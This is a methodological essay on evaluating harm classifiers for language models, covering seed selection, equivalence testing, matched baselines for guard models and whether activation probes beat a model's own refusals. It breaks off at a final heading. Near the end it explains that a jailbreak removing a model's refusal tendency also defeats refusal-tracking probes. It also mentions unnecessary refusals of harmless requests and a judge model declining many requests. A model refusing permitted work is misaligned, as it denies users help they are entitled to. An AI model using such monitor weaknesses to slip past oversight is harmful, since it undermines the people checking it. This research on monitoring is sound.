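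They trained each design with 100 seeds, chose the threshold and the best seed on validation data, and then measured that seed's error on test data. The table also lists the error of the median seed and the lowest test error of any seed. The selected design averages a probe's token scores over short windows of text and keeps the highest average. The wide version has 20 sets of learned weights and takes a simple maximum over tokens when it scores a text.

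| Design | Median seed | Seed picked on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention probe (weights tokens by learned importance) | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Selected design | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Wide version with simple maximum | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

Kramár and colleagues report median-seed errors of 0.064 for the linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. In their detailed results, the lowest median is 0.027, and 0.025 appears only for seeds picked on validation data, but the gap between the linear probe and the best design is large either way. Picking the seed on validation data lowered the error by an average of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across designs. They conclude that the choice of design matters much more than the choice of seed.

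That holds for the gap between the linear probe and the best designs, but not for smaller gaps. With seeds picked on validation data, the attention probe loses to the selected design, with an error of 0.035 against 0.026. If the team had picked seeds on the test data, the attention probe would have won, with an error of 0.018 against 0.022. The wide version would also have tied with the selected design, although its median error is almost three times as high.

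To compare two designs, Kramár and colleagues resampled each design's 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation error from each sample, and recorded which design's pick had the lower test error. The selected design beat the linear probe in every round and the attention probe in more than 99.6%. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites and improves programs, in 51% of rounds. That is about what chance would produce, even though the results table puts the AlphaEvolve design ahead, with an error of 2.53% against 2.64%. A third leading design beat the attention probe in just over 91% of rounds. The paper lists this among its significant results, although it falls short of the usual 95%.

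These frequencies reflect only chance variation in training. The test prompts stay the same in every round, so a frequency of 1.0 doesn't show that the result would hold on other prompts. The study's error bars also cover only one source of variation each. For probes, they show how much the error would vary with another 100 seeds, and for the prompted language models, they show how much it would vary with other test prompts. A fair comparison between the two needs error bars for the probe that cover both seeds and test prompts. Some test sets are also small for the conclusions that rest on them. The false-alarm rate on very long prompts comes from 812 prompts, so eight more or fewer false alarms change it by about one percentage point.

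Most teams can't train with 100 seeds, but a few are much better than one. Suppose a recipe's scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds. With one seed per recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 1.4 points from seed variation alone. With five seeds per recipe, it falls to about 0.6 points. Detecting a one-point gain with 80% power takes about 16 seeds per recipe. The test items add further uncertainty.

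A guard that samples its verdict can also give different results from run to run without retraining. Young ran five guards for the main results and again in a test of prompt templates, apparently with the same template, and each guard's accuracy differed by 0.1 to 0.8 points between the two.

### The best of ten

Suppose a team tries ten variants of a classifier that are all equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed error. The variants' average score is close to the truth, but the highest isn't. The expected maximum of ten standard normal values is

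10 × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx = 1.54,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the normal distribution function. The best variant therefore looks about 1.5 standard errors better than the average of the ten, without being any better.

| Equal variants tried | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 3.5 |

With a standard error of 0.011, as in the AUC example, the best of ten equally good variants will, on average, score 1.7 points above their mean by chance. Testing the variants on the same items reduces this lead, because they share some of their sampling error and the shared part doesn't affect their ranking. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the lead is multiplied by √0.2 and shrinks to 0.8 points, which is still about the size of many published gains.

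In an experiment on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that the best of 100 seeds, judged on test data, on average had an AUC 1.1 points above the median seed's. They similarly attribute a large early improvement in their AlphaEvolve search, which tried about 2,500 designs, to lucky seeds. They reduced the noise by training several seeds for each design.

The remedy is to pick the variant on validation data and run only the winner on the test data. The winner's test score isn't inflated the way its validation score is, because the test data wasn't used to choose it. Majhi and colleagues found that picking among the saved training states of Mamba-130M by test results instead would have added at most 0.1 points of F1 on their three jailbreak sets but up to 1.9 points on other tasks.

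Choosing the best prompt template or metric after seeing the results can also inflate a gain. In Young's template test, the smaller ShieldGemma scored 63.2% with its own template and between 48.6% and 69.3% across all seven templates, so a team that reported only the best one would gain about 6 points over the default. Some of that gain comes from the wording itself, but measuring how much would require testing the templates on new prompts.

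Kramár and colleagues changed their metric once after seeing results. They raised the weight of a miss from 1 to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. With the original weights, the selected probe beats a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an error of 0.88% against Gemini's 0.94%. Under the new weights Gemini does better, because the probe's error is 2.64% and Gemini's is 2.21%. The reason for the change was sensible, and they printed both sets of results, so readers can see that the ranking depends on the weights.

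### Significant, important and equal

A statistically significant gain can be too small to matter. The comparison by Harsh and colleagues used 79,331 texts. With that many texts, if two classifiers disagree on 10% of them, a gain of 0.3 points in accuracy is detectable. Whether that gain is worth having depends on the operator's costs. Significance also doesn't show what caused a gain. LightGBM's lead over the SVM, for example, could be partly due to its tuned threshold.

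A non-significant difference does not prove that two classifiers are equal. In OSGuard, the prompted Claude guard and DeAction differ by only 2.2 ± 5.6 points in accuracy, but the prompted guard caught 48% of the 128 unsafe actions and DeAction caught 21%. That is a difference of about 35 actions, or more than three standard errors even on the least favourable assumptions. Their overall accuracies are close because DeAction did better on the other two labels combined.

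To show that two classifiers are practically equal, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, before the test. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, the data support practical equality. If it doesn't, either the result is inconclusive or the difference is real. The next table applies a margin of one point to some of the comparisons above. The first three intervals are calculated from the counts of disagreements that Majhi and colleagues report.

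| Comparison | Items | Difference in accuracy, with 95% interval | Inside ±1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only SVM minus extended SVM | 5,924 | +0.08 (−0.20 to +0.37) | Yes |
| LightGBM minus word-only SVM | 5,924 | +0.68 (+0.27 to +1.08) | No |
| Mamba-130M minus PromptGuard | 3,296 | −0.67 (−1.37 to +0.04) | No |
| GPT 5.1 minus Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 324 | +3.1 (−3.1 to +9.3) | No |

The differences in the first, third and fourth rows are not statistically significant, but only the two SVMs have been shown to be about equally accurate. For GPT 5.1 and Claude, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a large gain.

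Showing that two classifiers are equally accurate within a margin takes slightly more data than detecting a gain the size of that margin. If the two are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of the items, a test with a margin of one point needs about 8,560 items for 80% power. The usual version of this test uses a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. A team replacing an expensive guard with a cheap one can check only the lower end of the interval, since it doesn't matter if the cheap guard is better.

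The margin should apply to recall and the false-alarm rate separately. With a two-point margin on accuracy, Mamba-130M and PromptGuard would count as equal on the test set where 97% of the prompts are harmful, even though PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt there. PromptGuard correctly classified 81 prompts that Mamba-130M got wrong, almost all of them attacks, while Mamba-130M correctly classified 59 that PromptGuard got wrong, nearly all of them harmless.

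## Baselines for guard models

A gain can be too large to be due to chance and still not come from the new method. The new guard may have had more training data, a better base model or a more carefully chosen threshold. A matched baseline rules out these explanations because it differs from the new guard only in the factor that the paper claims caused the gain. The right baseline therefore depends on the claim.

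| Claim | Matched baseline |
|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning makes a guard more accurate | The same base model, trained on the same examples with labels only |
| A new dataset makes guards more accurate | The same training recipe on the old data |
| A new loss function helps | The same base model and data with the ordinary loss |
| A small guard can replace a large one | The large guard as released, on the same test items with the same scoring code |

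### What to match

Comparisons of guard models can be unequal in at least seven ways:

- Training data. New data can raise a guard's score without any new method.
- Base model. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset behind WildGuard, which has a Mistral base. Both guards had an average F1 of 0.832 on safety tests. On custom policies, which are rules written for one application, the Llama version scored 0.845 and WildGuard 0.688.
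- Tuning effort. This covers how many settings a team tries and how long it trains. Teams tend to spend more effort on their own method. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, searched over learning rates and batch sizes for their own guard but ran the competing guards as released.
- Threshold rule. Both guards need the same one, whether tuned or default.
- Text and policy shown to the guard. In DynaBench, the test set Hoover and colleagues built, each conversation comes with its own rules, such as a limit of three sentences per reply. Llama Guard has no category for that, so they added one called "Policy Violations" to its prompt.
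- Scoring code. This code turns a guard's output into a verdict, and it needs a rule for unusable output. When Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, asked GPT-4o to judge texts, it declined about 37% of the requests. They counted these texts as harmful, or as refusals in the refusal task.
- Test items. Two guards need scores on the same items, including those on which one of them fails to answer.

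Leaving out unanswered items can change a guard's F1 as much as a new method does. Suppose a guard returns no usable verdict on 50 of 500 harmful prompts, catches 400 of the other 450, and raises 50 false alarms. Dropping the 50 unanswered prompts gives an F1 of 0.889, while counting them as misses gives 0.842.

### Data or method

Papers often introduce a new method and a new dataset together. Suppose an old method scores 80 after training on old data, and a new method scores 85 after training on new data. The reported gain is 5 points. If the old method scores 84 when someone trains it on the new data, the gain splits into

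85 − 80 = (85 − 84) + (84 − 80) = 1 + 4.

The method accounts for 1 point and the data for 4. But this split can depend on the order in which the two are changed. A fourth training run, with the new method on the old data, shows whether it does. Suppose that run scores 83.

| | Old data | New data | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| New method | 83 | 85 | +2 |
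| Effect of the method | +3 | +1 | |

The new method adds 3 points for a team that has only the old data, but 1 point for a team that has the new data. If the new dataset is public, the 1-point figure is more useful because any team can train on that dataset.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *UNIGUARD*. They rewrote 1,000 public safety cases in several forms, including conversations and logs of the steps an AI agent takes, then fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the resulting 8,482 texts. F1 on ATBench, a test set of agent logs, rose 56.57 points, from 9.83 to 66.40.

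Qwen3Guard is designed for prompts and replies. Its F1 of 9.83 on agent logs implies that it caught only about 5% of the unsafe ones, unless its precision was very low. Beating it on these logs shows that the new guard can handle a kind of input that Qwen3Guard can't, but it doesn't show whether the new training method is better than ordinary fine-tuning.

The abstract compares UniGuard with the released Qwen3Guard, but the paper also includes a baseline trained on the same data. UniGuard's method adds two terms to the usual classification loss. A contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal vectors for different versions of one case. A calibration loss penalizes confidence that is out of line with the model's results on other versions of the same case. The results with and without each term are:

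| F1 | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard as released | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 | 23.59 |
| New data, classification loss only | 46.67 | 55.02 | 65.50 | 55.73 |
| With calibration loss added | 42.58 | 37.61 | 64.42 | 48.20 |
| With contrastive loss added | 65.99 | 66.82 | 74.77 | 69.19 |
| With both (UniGuard) | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 | 68.70 |

Ordinary training on the new data accounts for 36.84 of the 56.57 points gained on ATBench, and the two added losses account for the other 19.73. The 36.84 points include the effect of replacing Qwen3Guard's written verdict with a new classification layer. Averaged over the three test sets, the added losses contribute 13 of the 45 points, which is a large gain for a method but less than a third of the total.

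Pham and colleagues credit the contrastive loss with an average gain of 20.5 F1 points, because removing it from the full system lowers F1 by that much. Adding it to the plain baseline raises F1 by only 13.5 points. The figures differ because the calibration loss alone lowers F1 by 7.5 points, and the contrastive loss makes up for that when both are present. A team that wants only a high F1 could leave out the calibration loss, but UniGuard's confidence scores would then be much less reliable.

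The threshold may also explain part of the gain. If half of the logs in a test set are unsafe, flagging every log gives an F1 of 66.7, slightly above UniGuard's score on ATBench. The released Qwen3Guard flags very little on that benchmark, so lowering its threshold might raise its F1 a lot without any training. Recalibrating the baseline's threshold would show how much, and false-alarm rates would show how well either guard separates safe logs from unsafe ones.

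### Reasoning and the choice of baseline

To train GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues took labelled examples from four public datasets and had GPT-4o write a reasoning trace for each, explaining step by step how to reach the known label. They trained Llama models to produce the trace and then the verdict. In a further stage, they trained on hard examples, for which the model had given both right and wrong verdicts across several attempts.

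The 8-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 84.0 over the three usual tasks (prompts, replies and refusals). The size of its lead depends on which baseline the reader chooses, even though every guard in this table starts from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Baseline | Average F1 | GuardReasoner's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 63.3 | 20.8 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 67.5 | 16.6 |
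| Labels only, WildGuard data alone | 78.9 | 5.2 |
| Reasoning, without the further stage | 83.3 | 0.7 |

The abstract uses the lead over Llama Guard 3. The guard trained with labels only on all four datasets should be the matched baseline, because it has the same base model and nearly the same examples as the guard trained with reasoning. But it scores 11 points lower than the guard trained on one of the four datasets, mostly because its F1 on refusals is 56.6 instead of 87.7. More data of the right kind rarely lowers a score this much, so something probably went wrong in that training run, which makes a lead over this baseline weak evidence for the value of reasoning.

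The 1-billion-parameter version has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.0 with reasoning and 74.7 with labels only, a gain of 6.3 points. But the label-only guard's three task scores average 72.3, so one of the figures in that row must be wrong.

### LeanGuard

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) repeated the comparison with a new label-only baseline, using GuardReasoner's corpus of 127,465 training examples. Each example has a reasoning trace and a label for each of three tasks. One version of each model learned to write the trace and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Both versions used the same data, optimizer and training schedule.

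Na trained each version with three seeds and tested it on GuardReasoner's 13 test sets. The F1 scores below are averages over the same three tasks.

| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 ± 0.26 |
| GuardReasoner-1B, as released | 1.24 billion | 82.05 | – |

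The Llama row compares two versions of the same base model that differ only in reasoning. The version with reasoning scores 0.07 points lower, so there is no sign here that reasoning helps. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.4 points for each version, which gives the difference a standard error of at most 0.33 points. With only three seeds per version, the data are compatible with a benefit from reasoning of up to about 0.8 points, but not with anything like the 6.3 points that Liu and colleagues reported for the same base model.

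The difference between the two papers comes mainly from the baseline. Na's label-only Llama scores 6.7 points higher than the original one, while the two versions with reasoning score about the same (81.35 and 81.0).

Reasoning lowered T5-base's F1 by 7 points. Na treats this as supporting evidence only. A model this small may generate poor reasoning traces, whose errors then lead to wrong classifications, so the result is weak evidence about larger guards.

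### What the encoder result leaves open

LeanGuard is a text encoder that outputs its labels in a single pass. It scores 0.85 points higher than GuardReasoner-1B, so a guard a third of the size can be accurate enough for these test sets without writing any reasoning. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation.

This comparison can't show that leaving out the reasoning caused the lead, because the two guards also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, and ModernBERT is the newer base. Na therefore claims only that the encoder is sufficient.

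The difference in recall is much larger. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the encoder catches 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard catches 10.1%. Reasoning is a likely cause, because Chegini and colleagues found a similar drop in their experiment using the same base model. But Na's comparison again involves different architectures, and the result depends on how the reasoning guard's score is produced.

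Na used the probability of a "harmful" verdict after the reasoning as the score, and this probability is usually close to 0 or 1. An operator could instead run the guard several times and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score. That might rank texts better, but it would make an already slow guard several times slower.

Na also trained LeanGuard on deliberately corrupted labels. Its F1 was 82.16 with 10% of the labels wrong and 80.56 with 30% wrong, so the encoder tolerates noisy labels well. The only other model in this experiment was a label-only T5, so the results can't show whether a reasoning guard would have done better or worse.

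According to Na, the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na regenerated the guard's reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. This is weak evidence, because reasoning that reliably corrected a first mistake would also lead to the same verdict each time. A probe on the model's activations gives more direct support. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

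LeanGuard has other limits. It is a preprint by a single author. Na trained each model for one pass through the data, while Liu and colleagues used three. Na also adapted the Llama models with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, whereas Liu and colleagues trained all the weights. Na concludes that the same-base result also holds at 3 billion parameters, but the published comparison at that size is between GuardReasoner-3B and the encoder.

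### Other tests of reasoning

At least two earlier studies compared guards trained from the same base model with and without reasoning, although Na writes that earlier work lacked such a test. Liu and colleagues ran a weak version. Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a better one, training Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data with and without reasoning traces. They also trained a mixed version to answer both ways, using half of the examples in each format.

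| Training and use | F1, safety tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Mixed training, answers without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Mixed training, answers with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On safety tests, full reasoning adds 0.9 points, only slightly more than Na's results allow. The mixed version does better still, whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so an operator could get the benefit on these tests without the delay of writing it out. Training on reasoning traces and writing out reasoning for every text are therefore separate methods, and each needs its own baseline.

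Reasoning helps more on custom policies, by 3.3 points. Nearly all of that comes from CoSApien, one of the two test sets, where F1 rises from 0.818 to 0.882. The gain on the other set is 0.5 points. CoSApien's policies can contradict the usual definition of harm, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. Na similarly expects reasoning to be more useful for policies with several steps or conditions.

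*OmniGuard* (2025) reports another benefit of reasoning, for a guard that also handles images, video and audio. Training on labels alone lowered accuracy on two of three tests that combine several kinds of input, while training with reasoning improved it on all three. Together, these studies suggest that reasoning adds at most about a point of F1 on the standard text benchmarks but can add more on unusual tasks.

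### Tuning effort

Poor tuning of the older method has long inflated reported gains. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand argued that simple classifiers usually perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that the remaining difference is often smaller than the uncertainties that comparisons ignore. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim studied methods that train neural networks to place similar images close together. Papers from the previous four years often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of much older methods, but most of that progress disappeared when the three researchers gave old and new methods the same network and the same search for good settings.

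Guard models are just as sensitive to tuning. A longer training schedule raised LeanGuard's F1 from 82.90 to 83.37, and this gain is more than half of its lead over GuardReasoner-1B. Training a new guard for longer than the baseline could therefore produce a reported gain of about half a point.

It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning trials and the same validation data, then use the best settings for each, than to give them all identical settings. A learning rate that suits an encoder may be poor for a model that generates text, so using it for both would favour the encoder. If one method has far more settings to choose, a paper can also show how each method's score rises with the number of trials.

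Researchers can check for undertrained baselines by looking for implausible results. A larger model that scores well below a smaller one, or a guard that gets much worse with more relevant data, probably needs another training run before anyone uses it as a baseline.

### Scores copied from other papers

Running every competing guard takes time, so authors often copy published scores into their tables. This can mix results from different versions of a test set or from different scoring rules. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* sets a strict rule for its collection of guardrail scores. Two scores are comparable only if they belong to the same cohort, meaning that they share

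- the revision of the dataset,
- the mapping from the guard's labels to harmful and harmless,
- the metric,
- the rule for choosing the threshold, and
- the harness, which is the code that runs the guard and scores its output.

The software never ranks scores from different cohorts in the same column. For example, it separates scores on two releases of ToxicChat, and the best F1 at any threshold from F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

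The published scores of two guards show why this is necessary. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, ran 35 guards in one harness, including their own. Their F1 scores on ToxicChat differ greatly from those in other papers:

| Guard | Oblakov and colleagues | Other paper |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.53 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.75 (Pham and colleagues) |

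The papers may have used different releases of ToxicChat, which differ in their share of harmful prompts. For Qwen3Guard, they may also have treated the "controversial" label differently. In the shared harness, HiveTraceGuard-Pro scores 0.51 and leads Llama Guard 3 8B by 21 points. If Oblakov and colleagues had copied Llama Guard's score from the GuardReasoner paper, HiveTraceGuard-Pro would have trailed by 2 points.

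The same guard can get different scores on the same texts. Oblakov and colleagues scored HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 945 replies with two harnesses of their own and got F1 scores of 0.756 and 0.671. Only about 61 of the replies are harmful, so a few changed verdicts have a large effect on F1.

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness used to compare guards | 51 | 10 | 23 | 0.689 | 0.756 |
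| Internal harness | 50 | 11 | 38 | 0.568 | 0.671 |

One more miss and 15 more false alarms lower F1 by 8.5 points. On the larger set of disguised prompts, the two harnesses' F1 scores differ by only 0.1 points, even though one harness has 25 more false alarms and the other has 15 more misses. Close F1 scores therefore don't prove that two harnesses give the same verdicts.

Copying a baseline's score from another paper is riskiest when the gain is small. LeanGuard leads GuardReasoner-3B by 0.40 points, but Na took GuardReasoner-3B's score of 82.50 from the GuardReasoner paper. When Na rescored the released GuardReasoner-1B, the result was 82.05, compared with 81.75 in that paper's main results. The two scores for the same model differ by 0.30 points, which is nearly as large as LeanGuard's lead.

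If a guard isn't available to run, authors can include its published score, but they should keep it separate from their own measurements and cite the source. They can also rerun one guard that appears in both their paper and the source paper. If its two scores differ by several points, the copied scores aren't reliable enough for comparisons that depend on small differences. If the scores agree, that is some reassurance, but other guards may still not match because they may use different labels or a different prompt format.

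The cohort rule ensures that two guards' scores measure the same thing, but the guards may still have different training data and base models, so sharing a cohort isn't enough to make one a matched baseline for the other. Even if the released Qwen3Guard and UniGuard shared a cohort on ATBench, the 56.57-point difference between them would reflect both the data and the method.

### Methods and products

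Forcing two methods to share every setting can make one look worse than it is if it needs conditions that the other doesn't. For example, a reasoning guard has to learn to write long explanations, so one pass through the data may be enough for a label-only guard but too little for a reasoning guard. The released GuardReasoner-1B had more training than Na's models, and its F1 of 82.05 is 0.63 points above that of the briefly trained label-only Llama. Even with this advantage, its lead is small, so short training is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from reasoning on these test sets.

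A practical objection to retraining guards on the same data before comparing them is that buyers choose between whole systems. An operator who needs a guard now doesn't care whether its accuracy comes from the data, the base model or the loss function. Artificial Analysis compares guards as whole systems, by average F1, recall and speed, and readers wouldn't expect it to retrain them first.

Both objections are reasonable, but they concern a different kind of claim. Everything else has to match when the claim is that a change in method, such as adding reasoning, makes guards better. When the claim is that one product is better for a certain use, each product can have its own training data, base model and recommended prompt, because these are part of what the buyer gets.

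UniGuard's results support both kinds of claim, but with different numbers. An operator who now runs Qwen3Guard on agent logs can compare the two products directly and may care about the full 56.57-point difference. A developer deciding whether to add UniGuard's two losses to an existing training recipe should look at the 19.73 points the losses add on the same data.

Product comparisons need to use the same scoring code, false-alarm budget and test items for every guard, and the items need to suit the buyer. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third of 35 guards across 19 groups of tests, but its developers created three of those groups and used them during development. On the 16 public groups, four other guards score higher. The Russian test sets may well matter most to a Russian-speaking service, but at least 27% of the Russian prompt-injection set overlaps with the guard's training data, so its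 recall of 0.999 on that set is probably too optimistic.

Speed also depends on the setup. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds in the main comparison and 32.75 milliseconds with other settings of the software that runs it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner-1B wrote about 13 times as many tokens per text as a label-only guard of the same size (254 against 19) but took only about three times as long (26.6 milliseconds against 8.4). Researchers who make claims about speed should therefore time both products on the same hardware and under the load that the buyer expects.

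## Baselines for classifiers that read a model's activations

Papers on activation probes often claim that a model's activations reveal harm that neither the prompt's wording nor the model's behaviour reveals. This is a stronger claim than papers on guard models make. Zhao and colleagues (2025) based their probe, Latent Guard, on this idea. They reported that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a probe might still detect a harmful request after a jailbreak has caused the model to answer.

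### Three baselines

A probe can reach a high AUC just by learning which words are common in harmful prompts. A text classifier trained on the same labelled prompts can learn this too, so it is the matched baseline for testing the claim that activations show more than the wording does.

An independent guard model shows whether an operator would do better with a ready-made product, but not what the activations contribute.

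The claim about behaviour should be tested against a baseline of the monitored model's own refusals. A model that refuses a prompt has in effect flagged it, so refusal has a recall and a false-alarm rate like any other classifier. An operator gets these flags without a separate classifier, and a probe that finds fewer harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate is a poor replacement for them.

### Can activations add information?

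Gao sets out an argument that they can't. Let O be the text the monitored model reads, Y the label, and A = f(O) the activations that a fixed model computes from the text. Anyone who knows O can calculate A, so

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where the left side is the information that A adds about Y for someone who already has O. Any rule h(A) that uses activations is also a rule h(f(O)) that uses the text. The best possible text classifier is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

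Nobody has the best possible text classifier, so activations may help even when the text determines the label. Suppose a prompt contains two six-digit numbers and the label depends on whether their product is above a certain value. A classifier that counts words can't work this out, but if a language model has already done the multiplication, a simple probe may be able to read the result from its activations. Activations could similarly make harm easier to detect, with fewer labeled examples or less computation.

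Each version of the claim needs its own experiment:

- A probe's score on new data shows whether the activations contain a usable signal.
- A comparison with a text classifier trained on the same rows shows whether the probe extracts more than that classifier does.
- To show that activations save labels, researchers have to train both classifiers on, say, 100, 500 and 2,000 examples and compare the scores at each size.
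- To show that they save computation, researchers have to measure the cost of reaching the same accuracy.

The argument doesn't apply if the text classifier sees less than the model did, for example if its input leaves out the system prompt or a tool's output. A probe may then have information that the text classifier lacks, and the paper should state what was left out.

### Fifteen models on reworded prompts

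Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran all three baselines. They used 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 38 activation probes, which they call readers. The probes differ in method, training data and the token at which they read the activations. Some read them at the last token of the user's request, after the model has processed the whole request. Others read them at the last token before the reply, when they may already reflect whether the model will refuse.

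Every method did very well on new prompts from familiar sources. The activation probes had AUCs of at least 0.998, and Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 1.000. Classifiers based on sentence embeddings had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99; these use a text encoder to turn each prompt into one list of numbers. Classifiers based on word counts (TF-IDF) had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

The harder test set has 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all existing requests reworded to change how dangerous they sound but not what they ask for. The table gives medians over the 15 models for probes that read the end of the request. Every classifier except Llama Guard 3 was trained on the same 2,000 examples per class.

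| Classifier | AUC | Harmful prompts caught at the refusal's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 0.241 |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 0.315 |
| Probe with a small neural network | 0.809 | 0.360 |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 0.239 |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | 0.794 | 0.327 |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.811 | 0.349 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 0.395 |
| The model's own refusal | – | 0.321 |

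A paper that used word counts as its only text baseline would report that the linear probe gains about 6 points of AUC, with a statistically clear gain in 14 of the 15 models. The probe's gain over sentence embeddings is 1.5 points. That gain is statistically clear in only three models, and in one model the embeddings are clearly better. The difference disappears when small neural networks replace the linear classifiers.

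Here too, using activations didn't reduce the number of labeled examples needed compared with the baseline. With 500 examples per class, the best activation probe had an AUC of 0.77 and the linear classifier on sentence embeddings had 0.80. The encoder that produces the embeddings was also trained on large amounts of text, so its embeddings, like a language model's activations, help a small classifier learn from fewer labeled examples.

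### Matching the refusal's false-alarm rate

The last column of the table depends on how often each model refuses. For example, Qwen3-8B refused 24 of the 536 harmless prompts (4.5%) and about 479 of the 1,712 harmful ones (28.0%). To compare a probe with these refusals, Mishra and colleagues set its threshold so that it also flags 24 harmless prompts, then count the harmful prompts it flags. The original version of Latent Guard, trained on 100 examples per class, catches about 365 (21.3%), fewer than the refusals it was meant to improve on. It was clearly worse than refusals in 13 of the 15 models and clearly better in none.

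The linear probe and the linear classifier on sentence embeddings perform about as well as refusal. Llama Guard 3 beats refusal by a median of 6.8 points. Its AUC is almost the same as the linear probe's, but its detection rate for harmful prompts is 8 points higher at this false-alarm rate.

The same probes look much better when false-alarm rates are not matched. Mishra and colleagues also tried setting the threshold on familiar harmless prompts, about 1% of which the models refuse. With that threshold, the linear probe flagged more than 70% of the jailbreak-style and persuasively framed harmful prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, whereas the models refused 4.5% of them.

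For a typical model, the matched threshold is imprecise because about 24 harmless prompts determine it. The confidence intervals include this imprecision because each bootstrap round set the threshold again.

### Probes that did beat refusal

Several probes beat refusal when they read the last token before the reply. At this position, the original form of Latent Guard caught a median of 43.9% of the harmful prompts, and it was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none. On Qwen3-8B it caught about 620 harmful prompts, 141 more than refusal. It missed about 33 (7%) of the 479 harmful prompts that the model refused, but caught about 173 (14%) of the 1,233 that the model answered.

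Many of those 173 may not be real failures of the model. The refusal labels come from a search for phrases such as apologies, and a reply without a listed phrase counts as an answer. When a language model checked 135 such "answers" from three of the models, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals in different words. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 replies that the probe had flagged, and three or four complied outright. The probe catches some failures, but 12 replies are too few to show how many.

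The probe seems to do well because it measures how inclined the model is to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this with prompts on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let AUC_A be the AUC of A's probe for predicting which of these prompts A refused, and AUC_B the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = AUC_A + AUC_B − 1.

On these prompts, model A refuses exactly the ones that model B answers. A score that depends only on the text is the same for both models, so if it predicts A's refusals with an AUC of 0.7, it must predict B's with an AUC of 0.3, and Π is 0. A probe that follows its own model's decisions has a positive Π. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal word had a median Π of 0.49.

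All the probes that beat refusal had a Π of at least 0.25, with median gains of between 4 and 10 points. Probes with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points, and no probe fell between these two groups. More training data on harm made the linear probe at the later position worse. Its median gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to 3.2 with 500, and with 2,000 it was 2.5 points below refusal. Over the same range, Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. We would expect this if training on the extra labels made the probe track the model's decision less closely.

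A probe of this kind gives a useful early estimate, with little compute, of whether the model will refuse. It also picks up hesitation that a yes-or-no refusal label misses. But it isn't an independent check, because a jailbreak that fully removes the model's tendency to refuse will also lower the probe's score. The probe also reproduces the model's unnecessary refusals. For example, Gemma-3-12B refused a harmless question about synonyms because of one violent word, and the probe flagged the question too.

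### What the activations added

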